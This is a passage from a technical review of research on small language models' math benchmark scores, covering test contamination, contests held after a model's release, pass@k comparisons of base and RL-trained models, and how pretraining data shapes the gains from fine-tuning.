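iGSM consists of word problems generated by a program. All four small models are clearly more familiar with MATH and GSM8K than Pythia is, and Falcon3-3B comes close to the red-flag level on GSM8K. Senatorov and colleagues infer that models can solve much of the MATH test set by recall. The scores don't support that conclusion, because none of them reaches 80%, and training on many similar problems would raise them too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models have had much more of that kind of practice.

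Senatorov and colleagues also altered GSM8K, keeping each problem and its solution steps but giving the arithmetic signs new meanings, which they stated in the prompt. For example, a plus sign might mean the ordinary sum minus 2. They trained models both to state an answer directly and to write the solution as a list of operations, which a program then carried out using the new meanings. For Qwen3-4B, the program's result matched the new answer key on 44.3% of problems. The model's stated answer matched the new key on only 0.2% of problems and the original key on 42.0%.

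They interpret this as the model repeating memorised answers. The experiment shows that the model didn't follow the new definitions when it stated an answer, but it isn't good evidence of recall. The correct list of operations is the same whether the signs have their old or new meanings, so the model can write it while ignoring the new definitions. If it then works through the list with ordinary arithmetic, it will get the original answer even for a problem it has never seen. The two shares, 44.3% and 42.0%, are about as close as this explanation predicts.

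### Contests held after a model's release

The best protection against leaked questions is to test a model on a contest held after its release. *MathArena* does this with recurring competitions. The team usually tests models within a few days of a contest and marks on its leaderboard any model released after the contest. Each model answers every question four times, with the settings its developer recommends. A program checks whether each answer is equivalent to the key, a language model checks it again, and people review the cases where the two disagree.

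The team estimated that most models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024 by comparing them with human contestants. They assumed that a model should reach about the same human percentile on the 2024 exam as on the 2025 exam. QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba, scored nearly 60 points above the level expected for 2024.

This comparison assumes that questions that are harder for people are also harder for models. But the models tested averaged 69% accuracy in number theory and 49% in combinatorics, so a change in the mix of topics could help models more than people. Such a change might partly explain a modest excess, but almost certainly not one of nearly 60 points.

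*MathArena* includes few small models, because it mostly selects models that compete for the top score or perform best for their cost. The smallest it lists is DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, released in January 2025, shortly before that year's contests. It scored 20.0% on AIME 2025 and 11.7% on HMMT. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 28.7% for it on AIME 2024, but the 9-point difference between the two AIME scores could easily come from the choice of questions, since each test has only 30.

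Researchers can run the same kind of test later if a developer has published a model's weights. The weights don't change after release, so a model downloaded in 2025 can't have learned anything from a contest held in 2026.

### AIME 2025 and AIME 2026

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, tested several small models on recent contests, with 16 answers per question. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 46.5% on AIME 2024, 37.9% on AIME 2025 and 43.1% on AIME 2026. It dates from January 2025, so it could have trained on the 2024 questions but not the later ones. Its score was 3.4 points lower on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2024, which suggests that recalled questions did not contribute much to the 2024 score, unless the 2026 questions were easier. Its HMMT scores rose from 21.7% in February 2025 to 25.0% in November 2025 and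 26.9% in February 2026.

They also tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a reasoning model from 2025, but the paper lists some of its scores under the wrong contests. It gives 31.09% for AIME 2026, which is impossible with 480 answers, since 149 correct answers would give 31.04% and 150 would give 31.25%. The 57.29% listed under another contest equals 275 out of 480 and is probably the AIME 2026 score. If so, the model scored 63.5%, 48.5% and 57.3% on the three AIME contests, so it did not do worst on the newest one.

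*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists AIME scores for a wider range of small models. The six below came out between May and November 2025, after AIME 2025 and before AIME 2026. Qwen3.5-4B is left out because it came out in 2026 and Alibaba may have finished training it after that year's contest.

| Model | Size | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 36.7 | 41.0 | +4.3 |
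| Hunyuan-4B-Instruct | 4B | 66.5 | 57.7 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4B | 81.3 | 79.0 | −2.3 |
| Olmo-3-Think | 7B | 67.9 | 69.1 | +1.2 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | 7B | 70.2 | 76.0 | +5.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7B | 78.2 | 80.2 | +2.0 |

The average score was 66.8% on the contest whose questions could have leaked and 67.2% on the one whose questions could not have. Small models' high AIME scores therefore don't depend mainly on the models having seen the questions before.

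The comparison could miss a smaller effect, such as a leak that raised AIME 2025 scores by 5 points. AIME 2026 may have been easier for these models, and the comparison doesn't correct for difficulty as *MathArena* did with human results. The choice of 30 questions alone could also shift the difference between the two contests by around 10 points.

Comparing the models with each other avoids that problem, since all were tested on the same two contests. Hunyuan-4B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Tencent, lost 8.8 points, while the other five gained 2.2 on average. Some AIME 2025 questions may have been in Hunyuan's training data, or its developers may have chosen settings that suited that contest. But Xu and colleagues collected the scores of other developers' models from reports, leaderboards and official records, so Hunyuan's two scores may also have been measured under different conditions.

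### Qwen3-4B before and after training

These scores come from finished models, so they don't show whether the gain from fine-tuning carries over to new contests. Wu, Fu and colleagues tested this directly by measuring Qwen3-4B before, during and after training on mathematics. They trained one version with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from the Skywork model.

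| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.8 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.4 | 42.5 | 45.4 | 24.8 |
| RL, 100 steps | 55.0 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 29.4 |
| RL, 500 steps | 58.8 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| RL, 1,200 steps | 69.4 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 44.6 points on AIME 2024, 39.2 on AIME 2025 and 46.3 on AIME 2026. Alibaba released the model in April 2025, the same month that DeepMath-103K, the source of the reinforcement learning problems, was published. Neither the model's original training data nor those problems could have included questions from 2026. Recall of test questions therefore can't explain the gain on AIME 2026, which was larger than the gains on the two older contests. Supervised fine-tuning added 24.6, 20.8 and 29.2 points on the same three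 contests, again with the largest gain on AIME 2026.

Each contest has only 30 questions, so the small differences between these gains mean little. Wu, Fu and colleagues also finished their paper in October 2026, when AIME 2026 was already out, so they could have chosen settings that worked well on it, though that could hardly produce 46 points.

The low starting score may reflect how the model was run. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, in thinking mode, or answer faster without it. Wu, Fu and colleagues don't say which mode they used, but their scores suggest the faster one. They measured 11.9% on AIME 2024 for Qwen3-1.7B before training, while Li and colleagues measured between 42.9% and 47.5% for the same model. The untrained 4B model in the table also scored well below Li and colleagues' range, despite being more than twice the size. A short limit on answer length could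 also have lowered the scores.

The paper also calls its starting model Qwen3-4B in most places but Qwen3-4B-Base in one table. Li and colleagues measured an average of 7.3% for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 to 2026 and HMMT February 2025. The paper's starting model averaged 18.6% on the same four contests, so it was probably the assistant version, although the two teams may have used different settings.

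If it was, Alibaba had already trained the model to reason at length in its thinking mode, and reinforcement learning may have mostly taught it to do the same in the other mode. The speed of the improvement is consistent with this, since 33.3 of the 46.3 points gained on AIME 2026 came in the first 100 of the 1,200 steps. Running the starting model in thinking mode under the same conditions would show how much of the gain remains. Until someone does that, the result is strong evidence that the higher score holds on new problems but weak evidence that the training taught the model new mathematics.

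### How new the new questions are

A question can be new to a contest without being new to the internet. The first problem of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. *MathArena* found an older question on the website Quora that asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A model that had learned to solve it would only need to translate the contest problem into that form.

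*MathArena* concludes that the 8 AIME 2025 problems with online precursors did not affect the overall results. If AIME 2026 has a similar number of such problems, they could explain at most 27 points of Qwen3-4B's 46-point gain, and only if the model had solved none of them before training and all of them afterwards.

HMMT is a better check because the team found a precursor for only one of the 30 problems in its February 2025 contest. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on that contest from 11.7% to 38.1%, a gain of about eight questions, and the known precursor can account for little of it. The score on HMMT February 2026 rose by a similar amount, 24.2 points, and leaked questions can't account for any of that gain.

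A web search will miss many subtler similarities, though. Among the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces problems, the most common kind was a different problem with the same algorithm as its solution. Contest mathematics probably has many such pairs, and a dataset of 103,000 problems could cover a large share of the methods that the AIME tests. Human contestants also practise those methods on old papers, and their scores are still considered valid. But the AIME keeps the same format and a similar range of topics every year, so even a score on a contest held after a model's release doesn't show whether the model has broad mathematical skill or is just thoroughly prepared for this kind of contest.

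## What the base model can already solve in many attempts

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2026 by 46 points, but the model may already have been able to solve those questions in some attempts. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k, the share of questions solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If training only elicited an existing ability, the original model should catch up with the trained one at large k.

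### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample k answers to each question and check whether any is correct, but the result varies a lot from one set of samples to the next. Evaluators therefore sample a larger number n, count the c correct answers and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average.

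If 2 of 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%. There are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 answers, and C(14, 8) = 3,003 of them include no correct answer, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁸ gives 66% and underestimates pass@8 on average.

Training can raise pass@1 without making any new question solvable. On a ten-question test, a model might solve eight questions 12.5% of the time and never solve the other two. Its pass@1 would be 10% and its pass@256 almost exactly 80%. If training raises the success rate on those eight questions to 75%, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@256 stays at 80%. If the trained model can also no longer solve one of the eight, pass@1 is still 52.5%, but pass@256 falls to 70%.

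### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) with versions of the same models that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark.

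The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in percent.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, new problems | MATH-500 |
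|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@256 fell by 2.9 points even on the problems used for training, where pass@1 more than quadrupled. On the 821 new Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. MATH-500 is a partial exception. After 150 training steps, the trained model solved slightly more of its problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, but it lost that lead with further training.

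The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The version trained on GSM8K and MATH solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Less varied answers only partly explain why the trained model has a lower pass@k than the base model at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower at large k.

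The base model may also have recalled some AIME 2024 answers, since it could complete a few questions from memory. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on programming problems, most clearly with a 7B model that started from an assistant version.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest questions it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

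For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed the questions that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally answered correctly without writing any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest questions each model solved, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The samples are small, but they give no sign that guessing helped the base model more than the trained model.

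*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and reports that the base model often reaches right answers through flawed steps. Tu and colleagues note that this stricter measure often shows larger gains from RLVR than the ordinary one. But the experiment used a 32B model, and an 8B language model judged the reasoning. Both findings can also be true, since a model may usually reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still write one sound solution in 128 attempts.

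Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. They measured perplexity, the measure of predictability that Yan and colleagues used, and found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's text. However, they tested only two AIME questions, and an average over all tokens can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on ten choices, each of which has a 1% probability under the base model. These would raise the perplexity by only about 5% compared with choices the model was certain to make, yet it would make all ten in only one attempt out of 10²⁰ on average.

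### Much longer training

A common reply, relayed in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), is that these training runs often stop after a few hundred steps, too early for the model to find new ways of reasoning. NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5B model for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model failed even in many attempts.

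A companion NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes the method. The team trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model for about 16,000 GPU hours on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. GRPO's penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, so the team replaced that copy with a newer one from time to time to keep the penalty from stopping further progress.

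Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in a box when the instructions asked for a different marker.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked which questions the ProRL model and its starting model could solve. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 1,024 to 16,384 on other tasks. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL.

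| Questions solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,355 | 1,045 |
| Only the ProRL model | 5 | 31 |
| Only the starting model | 56 | 107 |
| Neither | 131 | 674 |

After ProRL training, the model solved only 5 of the 136 mathematics questions that the starting model had failed. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the trained model still scored higher at the largest number of attempts, so prolonged training probably added some ability there. It added much less in mathematics, where the distilled starting model was already strong.

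The number of losses is less certain. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the questions within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three questions. Random guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer in 8,192 attempts, and Wu and colleagues found that the starting model's answers were more varied. Luck could therefore explain this gap, but not most of the 56 losses in mathematics, because only 60 of the 1,547 questions came from the two AIME contests.

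### Adding solutions from a teacher

Distillation gives a model solutions that it might never have found on its own. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model solved more problems than its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts they tried.

Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts (pass@256), supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Compared with the base model, DAPO lowered pass@256 on four of the six benchmarks, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it on none.

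Reinforcement learning has a specific difficulty with very hard questions. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of containing a correct one, so more than nine groups in ten give GRPO no reward signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to motivate a method that combines reinforcement learning with a little help from a teacher.

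Their training has three rounds. In each round, they sample up to 256 answers per training question to measure how hard the question is for the current model. They then fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for questions at or just beyond the edge of the current model's ability. Finally, they apply GRPO to questions in a suitable difficulty range. The table compares pass@256, in percent, for three of their five models.

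| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| | AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 45.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| | MATH-500 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
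| | MATH-500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |

Across all five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 in 14 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 9.8 points. Ordinary RLVR lowered it in six comparisons, with an average change of −0.5 points, but the effect of ordinary RLVR depended on the model. For Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on every test and did better than the curriculum on two.

These results show that training that includes reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves in 256 attempts. They don't show that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Even a few solutions can have a large effect, as Yang and colleagues' ten worked examples did.

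The starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 20.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Another of the five models, an 8B reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. DeepSeek's much smaller 1.5B model scored far higher in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. A short limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could explain such low scores. If so, the curriculum may have taught the models to finish or format their answers, which would raise pass@256 even if they learned no new mathematics.

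Cai and colleagues also report that their trained models solved 226 of the 538 test questions that they had failed 256 times before training. However, 256 failures on a question show only that the model's success rate on it is probably below 1.2%. A model with a 0.3% success rate has a 54% chance of solving the question in another 256 attempts without any training. Sampling the untrained models a second time would show how many of the 226 they could solve without training.

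### Replacing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues looked for the particular choices that make a trained model better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on the 120 questions of AIME 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base and trained models write solutions together. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. If the tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled the next token from the base model.

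The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the combined system scored 18.4%. Zhang and colleagues define the recovery rate as

(combined score − base score) / (trained score − base score),

which was 90.5% on AIME. They repeated the experiment on MATH-500 with three pairs of models.

| Model | Base | Trained | Combined | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 106.6 |
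| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 86.5 |

The rate above 100% means the combined system scored higher than the trained model, but the 0.9-point difference could be noise.

The trained 4B model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the AIME gain. Since the word contains no mathematics, the base model must already have had the ability it brought out. Replacing some later tokens with the trained model's choices added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places gave less than a third of that benefit, so the trained model's choices mattered.

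Simple attempts to imitate those choices failed. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" at fixed points lowered the base model's score from 10.0% to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours solutions with a high probability under the base model. It recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and brought no consistent improvement on AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the base model's high-probability solutions more frequent, at least in the models and settings tested.

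Most tokens in a solution follow from grammar or from the previous step, so even models of very different ability would often agree on them. Agreement on 96% of tokens therefore does not show that the base model did 96% of the work. The other 4% is about 250 tokens in an average AIME solution of about 6,200. Many of these only changed the wording, but some started a check that led to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish that training created solutions the base model could not produce.

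Their tests also show more precisely where the base model catches up. The trained 4B model led its base by 4.6 points at 128 attempts, but the two were about level at 256, with 61.4% and 61.6%. The trained 8B model led its base by 2.6 points at 128 attempts and trailed it by 1.5 at 256. The combined 4B system solved 67.5% of the questions within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model. Better choices therefore don't require a loss of variety, though ordinary GRPO training produced both.

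### What reliability is worth

Reinforcement learning can still help a model with problems that it could already sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so it already had the ability, but a single attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time. A user who asked once would therefore usually have received a wrong answer before training and a right one afterwards.

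A user who doesn't know the answer and asks 64 times still needs a way to pick out the correct response. Good tests can do this for a program, and software can check some proofs. For most other questions, the user has to rely on something like majority voting, which won't find an answer that appears once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues say that they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's ability, not its practical usefulness.

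There is also no natural cut-off for how many attempts to allow when deciding whether a model could already solve a problem. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would solve any problem. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two, the problem will probably count as newly solvable in a test with 100 attempts, but it will count as already solvable in a test with 100,000. The pass@k results therefore support only a claim about a given number of attempts. In mathematics, ordinary RLVR has rarely enabled small models to solve problems that their starting models failed hundreds or thousands of times.

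Reliability on short problems can also make longer ones solvable. If a task has 20 steps and any error ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. Training that only makes known steps more reliable could therefore let a model solve long problems that the base model would almost never complete.

The base model may be the better choice, though, for a user who can easily check answers. On a puzzle task that involves counting legs, ProRL training raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model solved 40% and the ProRL model only 30%. Lost solutions also matter to a developer who plans more reinforcement learning, because the next round can reward only answers that the model still produces.

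## How pretraining shapes the gain from fine-tuning

If fine-tuning mostly draws out ability that a base model already has, the same training should help some base models much more than others. In an extreme example, training with random rewards raised MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math but generally not for Llama. Ordinary rewards also produce very different gains in base models of the same size, and in several experiments much of the difference came from the pretraining data.

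### Reasoning habits in two 3B models

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on randomly generated puzzles for 250 steps. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

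Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from around step 30. To find out what had changed, the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four habits in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result,
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another,
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps,
- backward chaining, or working back from the target to the given numbers.

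Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four habits far more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times its size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

A correlation between habits and gains in two models could be a coincidence, so Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama the habits, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. For the priming, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions to Countdown puzzles, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written using specified habits. After priming on examples with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Priming on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, left its score at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

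Llama did equally well after priming on solutions that all had wrong final answers. Yang and colleagues similarly found that wrong answers in ten worked examples did little harm. But a Countdown attempt that misses the target can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible checks, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning quality is unimportant.

When the priming examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that appear in the model's successful answers, which may be why Llama did not develop these habits without help.

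The researchers also changed the pretraining data. They selected web pages about mathematics that contained the habits, had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite them as questions with thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, this model performed about as well as Qwen. Llama improved much less from reinforcement learning when it had first been trained on a control set of the same size and format that contained few of the habits. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets, so imitation of a stronger model's style can't explain the difference.

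Gandhi and colleagues call the habits necessary for this kind of improvement. Their experiments more directly show that adding the habits was enough to close the gap between these two models on one puzzle. The researchers expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

### Mid-training Llama on mathematics

The gap between the two models also appears in ordinary mathematics. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same two base models with GRPO on competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially on easy and hard benchmarks, while Llama-3.2-3B barely improved and did worse on GSM8K. Llama typically gave a boxed answer before doing any reasoning, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

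They then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of various mixtures and repeated the reinforcement learning. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of refined mathematical web pages, led to much larger gains from reinforcement learning. With FineMath-4plus, another mathematical web collection, the gains were only marginal and the repetitive answers remained. Replacing a tenth of the mixture with long worked solutions raised scores further but made the reinforcement learning unstable. Raising the limit on answer length in stages helped stabilise it.

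The three final models are versions of Llama trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on another 20 billion that included long solutions, short solutions or both. The table shows their scores, in percent, before any reinforcement learning.

| Stage | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 8B, GSM8K | 8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 30.5 | 7.4 | 55.1 | 20.8 |
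| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 | 71.3 | 34.4 |
| Long solutions | 56.1 | 25.8 | 72.5 | 37.8 |
| Short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 | 77.1 | 38.6 |
| Both | 64.4 | 30.8 | 77.4 | 42.6 |

After reinforcement learning, the 3B version with long solutions performed on par with Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two versions were slightly behind. Llama's architecture therefore had not limited its performance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the 1B and 3B models, so the result for 8B is unknown.

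These scores may overstate how much Llama's general mathematical ability improved. The researchers deliberately chose questions and solutions that resembled competition benchmarks, and derived some of them from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would call this training on the test task. Some of the long solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so mid-training included some distillation.

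Scores before reinforcement learning were a poor guide to scores afterwards. Of the three 3B versions, the one with long solutions had the lowest MATH-500 score before reinforcement learning but the highest after it. In a separate run, checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. A developer who chose a base model by its benchmark score could therefore miss the one that would do best after reinforcement learning.

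### Models trained from scratch on synthetic problems

Neither Meta nor Alibaba has released its full pretraining data, so researchers experimenting on Llama and Qwen can't establish what the models had learned before fine-tuning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training a model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. The model has 100 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the 3B Llama and Qwen models.

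Each problem consists of linked quantities in a setting such as a zoo or a school, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then used GRPO to train on problems of various difficulties. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely excludes lucky guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The base model could already solve some of these training problems given many attempts. Training on problems far beyond the pretraining range did not produce such gains, probably because the model almost never earned a reward.

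This may explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Base models often overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts per problem (large k), but this happens on benchmarks that pretraining probably covered well. Studies that report new abilities tend to use unfamiliar synthetic tasks. It is uncertain how far such gains extend to real competition problems, because a 100-million-parameter model trained on only one kind of word problem is a very simplified case.

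A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of two-operation problems in a new setting. At 0% or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning did not enable the model to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. A small amount of simple pretraining data can therefore determine whether fine-tuning works, and it would be easy to overlook in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

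The third experiment divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. A combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations. Using most of the computation for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems.

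The *Reproduction logbook* for this paper, from a challenge at the ICML 2026 conference, confirmed five of the six claims it checked. The claim that failed was about rewards for correct intermediate steps, not pretraining or mid-training.

### Predicting the gain from pretraining

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the result of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. They needed many complete training runs, so they used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

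The researchers trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with written-out lines of possible play, and after that applied GRPO, rewarding the models only for solving the whole puzzle. The main analysis covers 36 runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, pretrained for different lengths of time.

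They describe a model's pass@1 on medium-hard puzzles by

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20).

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, in arithmetic operations, and N is the number of parameters. T is the number of pretraining tokens, and L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. At C = 10²⁰ the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score with that much reinforcement learning. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C.

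The fitted curve for the first term is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L).

A pretraining loss of 0.55 corresponds to a score of about 14% after reinforcement learning, and a loss of 0.50 to about 24%. A small improvement in pretraining can therefore make a large difference to the later score. The absolute rank correlation between loss and the later score was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰.

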